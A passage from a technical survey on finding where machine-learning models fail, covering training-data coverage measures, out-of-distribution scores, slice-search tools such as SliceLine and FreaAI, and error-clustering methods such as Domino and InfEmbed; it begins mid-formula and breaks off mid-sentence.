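$$d_k(x, D) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x' \in N_k(x, D)} \left(1 - \cos(e_x, e_{x'})\right)$$

Here *e* is an embedding and *N_k* is the set of the *k* nearest training examples, with *k* = 100. The cosine term is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

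The choice of *k* acts much like the threshold for patterns. Suppose a new image of a snowy night lies 0.05 from each of the 12 similar training images and 0.30 from the next nearest ones. With *k* = 10, its distance is 0.05, and the condition looks well covered. With *k* = 100, its distance is 0.27, because 88 of the neighbours show something else.

Distance from the training data has predicted errors well in some tests. *MIST* (2025) introduces a network that takes in a whole dataset and estimates how strongly its variables depend on each other. The network's error rose predictably with the average distance from a dataset's embedding to the 10 nearest training embeddings. This average predicted error better than the distance to the centre of the training data did.

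*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of data to train on. Subsets that covered the embedding space more fully generally produced more accurate models, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between coverage and accuracy (1 would be perfect agreement). This result is about whole training sets, so it does not show that distance can identify the individual inputs a model will get wrong.

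The value of broad coverage may also shrink as a dataset grows. In *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection*, Bi and Elena (2026) trained models of the forces between atoms on 10, 50 or 200 structures and compared them with models trained on 1,000. With 10 or 50, choosing structures spread across the embedding space came closer to the full-data results than choosing structures on which two models disagreed. With 200, choosing by disagreement gave force errors 0.46% to 5.89% lower. But choosing by disagreement required a model trained on all the data, so nobody could use it to decide what data to collect.

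The main weakness of distance is that the embedding may not represent the property that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. They used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the centre of each class and adjusts for how much those features normally vary. It separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats.

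### Density estimates

A density estimate is a formula for how tightly the training data is packed around each point. A point with low estimated density should have few similar training examples, but when the data has many dimensions, even the point with the highest estimated density can be far from every example.

Suppose an embedding has 100 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all 100 are zero. But the squared distance from that point averages 100, so nearly all examples lie about 10 units away. The density at the centre is about *e*⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times the density at that distance. A blank or average-looking input could therefore have a higher density than any real one.

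Li and colleagues found other problems with density estimates. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to a network's features for each class of photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they deliberately made the distributions fit the training data less well, the density estimate became better at detecting unfamiliar images. Density also depends on the coordinates, so rescaling the same data unevenly can change which inputs seem rare.

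They were testing whether density reveals that an input came from a different source. Someone looking for gaps has a slightly different question: how much similar data was the model trained on? Counting nearby training examples measures this more directly and avoids the problem of the empty centre.

### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score estimates how much an input differs from the training data, usually from the trained model's features or answers. The simplest score is the probability the model gives to its most likely answer, where a low probability suggests an unfamiliar input.

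A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an input is familiar. Confidence can be low on familiar inputs that are ambiguous, such as a photograph of several objects, and high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds set to correctly accept 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images were also accepted when confidence-based scores were used. On pictures of striped textures, these scores did no better than chance.

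The same kind of threshold did even worse with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its usual data, but the threshold accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, contains the same kind of question, so the model might have answered many of its examples correctly, in which case accepting them would have done no harm.

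Li and colleagues measured whether the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, which is different from predicting errors. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) separates the two and sorts a robot's attempts by whether the situation was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. An alarm based only on novelty would go off in unfamiliar situations that the robot handles well and would miss its failures in familiar ones.

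### Gaps that do not matter and gaps that do not show

The same distinction applies to pattern counts. Asudeh and colleagues found that a classifier trained on COMPAS data without women of "other races" was 39% accurate on that group, while one trained without men of "other races" was 59% accurate on those men. They suggest that the men's records were more like the rest of the data. Frequency can still predict performance well when the categories are the labels themselves. In *DRAGON* (2026), which sorts software projects into 239 topics, the model's success at finding a topic had a correlation of 0.859 with the logarithm of the topic's frequency.

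Some gaps cannot be filled because the combination of attributes does not exist. Asudeh and colleagues have an expert write rules to exclude these combinations, such as pregnant men. But for the COMPAS dataset they also excluded people under 20 who were not single, which is unusual but possible. That rule would hide a real group from anyone reading the results.

Lanus and Freeman illustrate coverage with a dataset of four animals that contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of attribute values. One missing pair is having hair and not giving birth to live young. The platypus has hair and lays eggs, so this pair does occur, although an expert might call it impossible.

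Dividing a continuous attribute into categories can also hide gaps. A "snow" column that counts light flurries and blizzards together may show thousands of examples even if none is a blizzard.

Nobody can count an attribute that wasn't recorded, such as the chest drains in the X-ray collections. People can add the missing labels, as crowdworkers do for images in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023). An embedding may also reflect an unrecorded attribute, but nobody can be sure in advance that it does.

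Developers can at least find out which recorded attributes affect a model's performance. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment that leaves one combination out of training at a time, retrains the model, and compares its performance on test images with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false alarms. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the camera's maximum viewing angle affected neither.

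### When the training data is secret

Many users of AI models cannot see the training data, so they cannot count its examples or measure distances to them. A developer could publish a list of the gaps without releasing the data. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes MithraLabel, a tool that includes maximal uncovered patterns in its summary of a dataset.

Without such a list, users can write down the conditions they expect and search their own test data for uncovered patterns. This shows which conditions they cannot test with that data, but not what the model learned. Users can also measure distances to a public dataset that they believe resembles the training data, although the results depend on how close the resemblance is.

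If the model's internal features are available, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) offers a way to choose which combinations of concepts to test first. It uses examples of single concepts to predict how reliably the model's features will preserve each one when several occur together. The method assumes that a model is more likely to fail on a combination if its features do not preserve the individual concepts. It ranks combinations by predicted difficulty, so a highly ranked combination was not necessarily rare in training.

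## Searching tables of data for weak slices

Counting training examples shows where a model might fail. A developer who also has test results can search for the failures directly if the data includes the relevant attributes.

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default on a loan. The bank's test table has a row for each borrower, with columns for the model's prediction, whether the borrower defaulted, and attributes such as age, income and late payments. The bank can work out the model's error on each row, then look for combinations of attribute values with unusually high errors.

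As with coverage patterns, the number of possible slices grows quickly as conditions are added. With 20 attributes of 10 categories each, there are 200 slices with one condition, 19,000 with two and 1.14 million with three. Search methods differ mainly in how many of these slices they examine and which they throw away.

### One or two attributes at a time

*WeakSpot*, a test in the Python model-checking toolbox PiML, divides the data by one or two attributes that the user picks, using one of two methods. Histogram slicing cuts an attribute's range into bins of equal width, ten by default, and merges neighbouring bins if they are all weak. Tree slicing trains a decision tree to predict the model's error on each row. The tree splits the data through at most three successive yes/no questions about the attributes, chosen to best separate high errors from low ones, which gives up to eight groups.

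WeakSpot ignores groups with fewer than 20 rows and flags the rest if their performance is worse than the average by a chosen ratio, normally 1.1. PiML's example uses data on credit-card customers in Taiwan and a model with an accuracy of about 82%, so the cutoff is 82% / 1.1, or about 74.5%. With the minimum raised to 100 rows, the test flagged one weak group when it used the latest month's repayment status, and five when it also used the status from the month before. One of the five contained 191 test rows and 800 training rows.

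The test divides the model's accuracy by 1.1 to get its cutoff, which makes it much less sensitive for accurate models. At 82% accuracy, the test flags a slice if its error rate rises from 18% to 25.5%. At 99% accuracy, the cutoff is 90%, so the error rate has to rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Squared error avoids this problem because the test multiplies the error by 1.1 to get the cutoff.

The default minimum of 20 rows is also low. If the model's true accuracy on a slice is 82%, its accuracy on a sample of 20 rows will fall below 74.5% by chance about 14% of the time, compared with about 3% for a sample of 100. By default, WeakSpot scores the model on its training data, which may hide most of the model's weaknesses if it has fitted that data closely.

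Tree slicing works only with measures that average a score over individual rows. AUC compares pairs of rows, so a single row has no AUC for the tree to predict. *SubROC* (2025) introduces a search that scores subgroups by AUC directly.

### Finding the ranges automatically

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool that tries sets of one, two or three attributes without the user choosing them. IBM Research's *Managing the risk in AI* gives the example of a bank that finds too many wrong loan decisions for people aged 45 to 60 on the US East Coast. The bank could stop making automatic decisions for that group or train a separate model for it.

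The first of FreaAI's two main ways of finding weak ranges works on a single numeric attribute. It measures the model's accuracy on the narrowest range that contains, say, 90% of the rows, then trims the range to 85% and measures again. If accuracy falls, the smaller range is weaker, and if it rises, the weakness is in one of the trimmed edges. FreaAI repeats this on different parts of the attribute until too few rows remain.

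FreaAI also trains a decision tree on each set of attributes to predict whether the model was right. FreaAI keeps only the branches where the model's wrong answers are concentrated, so the tree doesn't have to be accurate overall.

It then checks how easily chance could produce each slice. If the model is right on *K* of *N* test rows and on *k* of the *n* rows in a slice, the p-value is the probability that *n* rows drawn at random would include *k* or fewer correct ones:

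$$p = \sum_{x=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with a set of German credit records. Their model was right on 230 of 300 test rows (76.7%), but on only 14 of 21 (66.7%) in one slice defined by credit history. The p-value is 0.193, so the model would do at least this badly on about one in five random groups of 21 rows. The p-value would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 only if the model got 12 or fewer of the 21 right. With four times as many rows in the slice and the same accuracy, it would be about 0.01.

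The tool found many slices that passed. On US census data, a model predicted income with 85.2% accuracy overall, but with 79.7% accuracy for the 8,538 people aged 33 to 64 and 74.9% for the 3,019 of them who worked more than 40 hours a week. In the German data, the tool flagged the four borrowers aged 21, because the model was right about only one of them. The finding is plausible, since earlier work had identified age under 25 as a source of bias in that data, but four people are very weak evidence by themselves.

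The p-values also overstate the evidence, because FreaAI searches for slices where errors cluster and then tests those slices on the same data. Ackerman and colleagues call the test an initial sanity check and say they still need to account for the number of slices tested.

### Slice Finder's search from general to specific

Slice Finder, the method that Chung and colleagues introduced, starts with every slice that has one condition and adds conditions one at a time. To count as weak, a slice needs a loss that is significantly higher than the loss on all the other rows, and the difference also has to be large. Slice Finder measures its size as

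$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{slice}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the losses on individual rows. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In the loan example, Slice Finder would begin with slices such as "self-employed" and "renting". If the self-employed slice passed both tests, Slice Finder would report it without searching narrower groups within it. If the renting slice did not pass, it would go on to combinations such as "renting and new to the bank". At each step it tests the largest slices first, and it stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

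This gives short, readable results, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. A mild weakness among the self-employed would hide a severe one among self-employed people under 25. The search may also finish before it reaches any combinations of conditions. On the census data, Slice Finder did not start on slices with two conditions until the user asked for at least 70 results.

Chung and colleagues compared this search with a decision tree. A tree puts each row in only one group, so it can't report overlapping slices, and it may need a long list of conditions to reach the next weak group. Two of the tree's top five slices of the census data contained only seven and five people. The team also created weak slices in artificial data by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. The step-by-step search recovered these more accurately than the tree did, and grouping similar rows into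 clusters did much worse than either.

Slice Finder can save time by searching a random sample. With 1/128 of the census data, it ran about a hundred times faster, and its accuracy relative to the full search was 0.88. But that accuracy is measured by counting the people in the slices, so large slices dominate it. One of the top five slices in the full data had only 94 people, and a 1/128 sample would on average contain fewer than one of them.

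### SliceLine's score

In 2021, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the two tests with a single score and an exact search for the slices with the highest scores. They also noted that Slice Finder's rule against looking inside weak slices could hide the most interesting ones. For a slice *S* in a table of *n* rows, the score is

$$\text{score}(S) = a\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}} - 1\right) - (1-a)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

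Here *ē_S* is the average error on the slice, *ē* is the average error on the whole table, and |*S*| is the number of rows in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user sets *a*, which is above 0 and at most 1, to weight the two terms. The whole table scores 0, and SliceLine only reports slices that score higher.

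Suppose that the bank's table has 10,000 rows and that the 100 self-employed borrowers under 25 have four times the average error. With *a* = 0.95, the setting in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is

$$0.95 \times (4-1) - 0.05 \times (100-1) = -2.1$$

With *a* = 0.99 it is 2.97 − 0.99 = 1.98. The same slice therefore can't be reported at one setting but could be near the top of the list at the other.

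The reason is easier to see if the score is rewritten in terms of shares. Let *p* be the slice's share of the rows and *f* its share of the total error. The score is positive only if

$$f > p + \frac{1-a}{a}\,(1-p)$$

With *a* = 0.95, a very small slice must account for more than about 5.3% of the total error. The young self-employed borrowers would need to account for 6.2%, but they account for only 4%. With *a* = 0.99, they would need only 2%.

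Some slices are too rare to meet the requirement, however badly the model does on them. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of all borrowers. A slice with 0.1% of the rows would account for 2% of the errors even if the model got every row in it wrong. SliceLine would never report that slice with α set to 0.95. With α at 0.99, the model's error rate on the slice would have to be about 55%.

The paper's algorithm listing gives *a* = 0.5 as the default. At that setting, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1, so a slice would have to contain more than all of the error to qualify, which is impossible. Anyone looking for rare failures should choose *a* deliberately and check which slices it excludes.

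### How SliceLine avoids checking everything

Adding a condition to a slice can raise its average error but can't raise its number of rows or total error. SliceLine uses this to calculate the best score a combination of conditions could have before looking at its rows.

Suppose the model makes 500 errors on the bank's 10,000 borrowers, including 90 on the 1,500 who are self-employed and 24 on the 900 who are new to the bank. Borrowers in both groups can account for at most 24 of the 500 errors, or 4.8%. With *a* = 0.95, that is too few for a positive score, so SliceLine can discard the combination and every narrower slice within it. It also discards combinations that have too few rows or can't outscore the best slices found so far.

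For the remaining combinations, SliceLine turns every row and every slice into a list of 0s and 1s, then multiplies the two sets of lists as matrices. Each entry in the result is the number of a slice's conditions that a row meets. If a slice has three conditions, the rows with a 3 belong to it. Computers do this multiplication quickly, so SliceLine can check many slices at once.

On the census data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search slices with up to three conditions. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the two programs solve different problems and ran on different computers. Speed also depended heavily on the software. A second version of SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm wrote in R, took 200 seconds.

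Their largest test used 192 million rows of advertising data, with about 76 million attribute values. A cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. Only 209 of the 76 million values were common enough to meet the minimum slice size, so the search left out nearly every rare value at the start. It was exact for the slices it considered. On some of the other datasets, the team had to limit the search to three or four conditions because many attributes were correlated and even long combinations matched many rows.

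SliceLine can search any data described in a table. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies it to image attributes, where a slice might be men who are at least 90% hidden from view. A free Python version, *Sliceline* on PyPI, needs only the table and the list of errors.

### Choosing a minimum size

The four methods have very different rules for how small a slice can be. The last column applies these rules to the bank's 10,000 rows and 500 errors.

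| Method | Minimum size | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| WeakSpot | 20 rows, unless the user changes it | 20 |
| FreaAI | 2, or 0.5% of the number of errors if that is larger | About 3 |
| Slice Finder | No fixed minimum, but the slice must pass a significance test | Depends on the losses |
| SliceLine | 32 rows, or 1% of the table if that is larger | 100 |

FreaAI's stated minimum slice size is 0.5% of the model's errors, but its published results fit a minimum of 5%. The model made about 2,170 errors on the census data, and the smallest slice reported there had 108 rows, which is 5% of the errors. The other datasets also fit 5%. In the loan example, a 5% minimum would be 25 rows.

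A minimum size removes slices with too little evidence. Any narrower slice within a removed one is also too small, so the program can skip it. *AutoSlicer* (2022), another search, saves time this way.

But the amount of evidence depends on the number of rows in a slice, not on its share of the table. If 0.5% of borrowers belong to a slice, it has 50 rows in a table of 10,000 borrowers and 5,000 rows in a table of a million. Those 5,000 rows could give a precise error rate, yet SliceLine's 1% rule excludes the slice in both tables. A developer who wants to find rare failures should therefore set the minimum slice size as a fixed number of rows.

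To find rare slices with SliceLine, a developer has to lower the minimum slice size and raise *a* together. When Sagadeeva and Boehm varied the minimum alone from 10% of the table down to 0.01%, the lowest settings barely changed the best scores, because the score's size penalty still kept small slices out. The search also took more than ten times as long on some datasets. Changing both lets in many more slices that look weak by chance, so the results need checking on held-out data.

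### Where the bins begin and end

Slice Finder's step-by-step search and SliceLine work on categories, so someone has to divide numeric attributes into bins before the search starts. A badly placed bin edge can hide a weakness.

Suppose the bank's borrowers are spread evenly over the ages 20 to 69. The model is wrong on 20% of those aged 38 to 41 and on 5% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is 6.2%. If the bins are 30 to 39 and 40 to 49, each contains half the weak group and has an error rate of 8%. A bin from 35 to 44 would contain the whole group and have an error rate of 11%. If the bank only looked at slices with at least 1.5 times the overall error rate, it would find the weakness with the 35 to 44 bin but miss it with the other two.

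Equal-width bins are especially likely to hide weak slices when most values are small and a few are huge. In the census data, two of Slice Finder's top five slices were people with capital gains of exactly 3,103 and 4,386. FreaAI also found a weak slice with gains between 3,942 and 4,934. But Sagadeeva and Boehm cut each numeric attribute into ten equal-width bins, and capital gains in this data go up to 99,999. Their first bin covers everything below about 10,000, so it combines these small groups with the many people who had no capital gains.

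Bins with equal numbers of rows help with skewed values but can still split a weak group in two. Decision trees choose their own cuts but may fit them to chance errors. *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) instead builds several levels of intervals for each attribute, from broad to narrow, and lets the search choose between them. The paper reports that this finds anomalous subgroups better than one fixed level does, and that the results depend less on how the user sets up the intervals.

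### Many slices, one weakness

These searches often report the same failure as many different slices. In the German credit data, FreaAI's tree method reported 185 slices, although the model had made only 70 errors. Slice Finder's top five slices in the census data included one for married people, one for husbands and one for wives. The data contained 14,065 married people and a combined 13,869 husbands and wives, so the husband and wife slices together probably cover almost the same people as the married slice.

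Overlap can also make a harmless condition look like a weakness. Suppose the bank's search finds these two slices:

| Borrowers | Rows | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late with last month's payment | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Close to their credit limit | 300 | 66 | 22% |
| Both | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Close to their limit but not late | 100 | 6 | 6% |

Borrowers who are close to their limit have a high error rate only because many of them are also late. Among those who are not late, the error rate is 6%, close to the 5% for the whole table. A developer who fixed the model for everyone close to their limit would miss half of the late payers.

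Long combinations can include conditions that add very little. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies SliceLine to language models' answers, using recorded features of each question as the attributes. In one test, a slice with two conditions had an error rate of 88%, and a narrower slice that added a third condition had an error rate of 95%. The paper treats both slices as candidates to investigate and warns that a long combination is not evidence that each of its conditions explains the errors.

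*Divisi* (2025) helps people sort through overlapping subgroups with an interactive search and a map of how the subgroups overlap and how much of the data they cover. In a study with 13 data scientists and other practitioners, it helped them find surprising patterns and encouraged them to explore more thoroughly. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023), which notes that FreaAI can produce several thousand slices, combines selected slices into a single set of rules for recognising inputs on which the model may be unreliable. Overlap does little harm here because the rules are used only to decide which predictions to trust.

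### Bias that error rates do not show

A model can treat a group badly without making more errors on it. In a table of loan applicants from Godfrey and colleagues, the model made no errors on women but declined six of the seven women. Godfrey and colleagues then add an invented figure for how much more each declined applicant would have to earn to be approved. The average is 45.2 for women and 24.9 for men, in the table's units of income.

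This amount is called the recourse cost. Two recent tools, FACTS and REACT, search for slices where it is unusually high. REACT also looks for groups in which applicants have few or no ways to change the decision. These searches take longer than a search for errors because the program has to repeatedly change each applicant's details and rerun the model.

### Searching the training data for a cause

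Other methods search the training data for the rows that cause a bias. They estimate how much the difference between, say, the model's accuracy on men and on women would shrink if a slice of the training data were removed. Gopher (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) is one of these methods.

Godfrey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts whether people have high salaries. Suppose the training data mistakenly lists household income as the salary of federal government workers, and that most of these workers are men. The model would then predict high salaries for men too often. Removing male federal workers from the training data would reduce the bias, and this would lead the developer to the mistake in the data.

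Retraining the model without each possible slice would take far too long, so these methods estimate the effect of removing the rows. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) does this for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It uses machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular rows from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. On standard fairness datasets, it found training slices that accounted for a substantial part of the bias.

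Removing rows can reveal harmful data but not missing data. For a rare slice, Ackerman and colleagues suggest checking how the model does on that slice's training rows. If it does badly on them and there are few, the developer may need to collect more. If it does badly despite having many, collecting more is less likely to help, and the slice may need different treatment, such as its own model.

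## Grouping errors in images and text that have no labelled attributes

A table search requires columns of attributes, but image and text datasets often include little besides the correct answers. Slice discovery for such data usually has three steps. A program turns each validation example into an embedding, then groups examples with similar embeddings and similar mistakes. Finally, a person or another program describes what the examples in each group share.

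The grouping step has to balance similarity against error, because using similarity alone would mostly produce groups of ordinary images that the model handles well, and using error alone would put all the mistakes together even if they had nothing in common. The methods differ mainly in which embedding they use and how they combine it with the errors.

### How Domino groups and describes errors

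In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used embeddings that put images and text in the same space. For everyday photographs they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, which places a picture of a dog close to the words "a photo of a dog". CLIP represents specialised images poorly, so they trained similar networks on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and on recordings of brain activity paired with neurologists' reports.

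Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if it came from several overlapping groups. Within a group, the embeddings follow a bell curve around a centre, and the group has its own probabilities for the true label and for the model's answer. Domino chooses the groups to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

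Here *S_j* is group *j*, *z_i* is the embedding of example *i*, *y_i* is its true label and *ŷ_i* is the model's answer. The weight γ sets how much the label and answer count relative to the embedding.

The weight γ matters because a long embedding still has 128 numbers after Domino compresses it, while there is only one label and one answer. Suppose the model missed a collapsed lung in an image, and Domino is assigning that image to one of two groups of equal size with the same mix of labels. The model misses 90% of cases in group A and 10% in group B, so its answer favours A by a factor of 9. If each of the 128 numbers fits B 10% better, the embedding favours B by a factor of 1.1¹²⁸, or about 200,000. With γ = 1, the image would go to B. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which raises the factor of 9 to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so the image goes to A.

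A high γ therefore produces groups with many errors that may have little in common, while a low γ produces groups of similar images on which the model may do well. Eyuboglu and colleagues recommend lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if they contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the mix of predicted labels differs most from the mix of true labels. This measure could overlook a group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, because they would cancel out. Domino reduces this risk by starting each group with mostly one kind of example, such as false alarms.

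To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of misclassified cars might be "car". For one set of photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. Domino can't name a condition that is missing from its list of phrases.

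### Testing on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers test these methods by creating a weak slice on purpose and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests, each with a dataset, a trained model, and at least one slice on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower. They created the weaknesses in three ways:

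- They made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class.
- They made the right answer correlate with something irrelevant, as chest drains do with collapsed lungs.
- They gave some of a subclass the wrong labels.

The usual score is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered group's ten best-fitting examples that belong to the planted slice. It uses whichever group matches the slice best.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For rare slices of everyday photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first 35% of the time and in the top ten 57% of the time.

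But only 202 of the 1,235 tests (16%) used rare slices, and only 15 of those used X-rays. More than half (706) used correlations. The 36% therefore mainly reflects other kinds of weakness. Rare slices were generally harder to find than the rest.

The choice of embedding mattered especially for rare slices. On rare slices of everyday photographs, CLIP improved precision-at-10 by nearly 15 percentage points over the tested model's own features. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, where a model that relies on a feature such as chest drains has to represent it. A model that has rarely seen a condition may never have learned to represent that condition. A network trained only on images did as well as CLIP, so finding the slices did not require text, although Domino needs text to describe them.

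### Finding one high-loss area at a time

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, had introduced a year earlier, looks for the area of the embedding space where the model's average loss is highest. It gives each example a weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where *x_i* is the example's embedding, μ is the centre of the area, and a larger τ makes the area narrower. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without the minimum, the area would shrink to the single worst example. To find a second area, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

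The clearest result came from a model trained on English sentences to classify text as positive or negative. In a set of 20,000 Amazon reviews with no language labels, the first area Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings, so someone who read only those reviews would probably have missed the problem with Spanish.

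On photographs of faces, Spotlight found separate areas for side views, young children and faces in shadow. Results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were less clear.

The minimum size of an area limits what Spotlight can find. d'Eon and colleagues found no clear pattern in areas near 0.1% of the data, and chose minimums of 2% for images and 5% for other data. They also searched the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. An area with 2% of the total weight had to cover at least 1,000 images from at least 20 classes, so Spotlight could only find broad groups, such as tools or dogs.

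### PlaneSpot and a benchmark with known weaknesses

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that images would be easier to group if each were described by fewer numbers. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the model's own features for all the images of one class and compresses them to two numbers per image. It adds the model's confidence as a third number and groups the images by fitting a mixture model to all three. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

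They also built SpotCheck, a benchmark that uses artificial images and networks whose weaknesses are all known. Each network detects whether an image of simple shapes contains a square. The team chose combinations of features, such as a square with a circle, and mislabelled every training image that had one of these combinations. The resulting networks were wrong on almost all of those images and right on about 99% of the others. Since the networks had no other weaknesses, the team could also count false discoveries.

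A method was counted as finding a slice if the groups with at least 80% of their members in the slice together covered at least 80% of it. The team ran similar tests on photographs from COCO, a public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. Barlow, in the table below, is an older method that uses decision trees.

| Method | Slices found in SpotCheck | False discoveries in SpotCheck | Slices found in COCO |
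|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method found far fewer slices in real photographs. Domino overtook Spotlight on the photographs, partly because CLIP suits them better than artificial shapes. All four methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, and they often merged two weaknesses into one group. On the photographs, they also did worse on narrow slices, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras.

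SpotCheck is only a partial test of what happens when a model has too little training data. Its networks saw examples of each planted condition and learned the wrong answer from them, whereas a model that saw hardly any examples of a condition may not have learned a consistent answer. Plumb and colleagues say it is unknown whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels behave like natural ones.

### Grouping errors by their influences in the training data

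Two similar-looking images can be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore grouped test examples by which training examples had influenced the model's answers to them. The influence of a training example is how much the loss on a test example would change if someone removed the training example and retrained the model. Retraining for every example would take too long, so their method, InfEmbed, estimates the influence as

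$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z'* is the training example and *z* the test example. The gradient ∇*L* gives the change in loss for a small change in each of the model's parameters, and the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means the training example helped, and a negative one means it did harm.

A full list of the influences on a test example would have one number per training example. InfEmbed condenses this list into about 100 numbers, then uses them to group the test examples with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of several centres.

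The calculation takes account of errors without needing a weight like Domino's γ. If only the model's last layer counts, the similarity between the gradients of two test examples is

$$\left[(y_1 - p_1) \cdot (y_2 - p_2)\right] \times \left[x_1 \cdot x_2\right]$$

where *x* is the example's features, *y* is the true answer, and *p* is the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gave two collapsed lungs a probability of only 10% each. The difference *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9) for both, so the first bracket is 1.62. For a collapsed lung to which the model correctly gave 95%, the difference is (0.05, −0.05), and the first bracket for that case and either miss is 0.09. With the same features, a miss is therefore 18 times as similar to another miss as to the correct case.

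In Domino's own tests, InfEmbed did much better than Domino on rare slices of photographs and X-rays. Its precision-at-10 was 0.65 against 0.40 on photographs and 0.57 against 0.39 on X-rays, though the X-ray result rests on only 15 tests. The two were close on brain recordings, at 0.64 for InfEmbed and 0.60 for Domino. On part of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the slices and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

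InfEmbed is useful for studying thin training data because developers can list the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on a group. In a test on ImageNet, the team searched for groups of at least 25 images with an accuracy of 40% or less, and found 25 groups containing 954 images in total. One group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed predictions on this group came from several classes, including barometers and odometers, and all showed something like a clock hand. The team concluded that the model was confusing clock hands with thin snakes.

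In a test on news stories, InfEmbed found 139, mostly about technology companies, that the model had classified as business but that were labelled science and technology in the dataset. Those labels may have been wrong. Low accuracy can therefore come from misleading training examples, bad labels or too few examples, and each needs a different remedy.

InfEmbed can only show which examples the model learned from, because an example missing from the training data has no influence. To find out whether the training data has a gap, a developer still has to count the training examples that resemble the group. Wang and colleagues also note that the validation set must contain the kind of error developers want to find. InfEmbed needs the training data and access to the model's internals, whereas Domino needs only the model's answers.

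### Starting with a description

*GH-ESD*, from December 2025, reverses the usual order by writing the descriptions first. It looks for weaknesses in object detection, where a single image can contain both correct and incorrect detections. A language model lists conditions that could make the task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then describes parts of the sample images, and the language model uses features that recur in those descriptions to propose more conditions.

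The vision-language model then judges how well each object fits each hypothesis. Its score is

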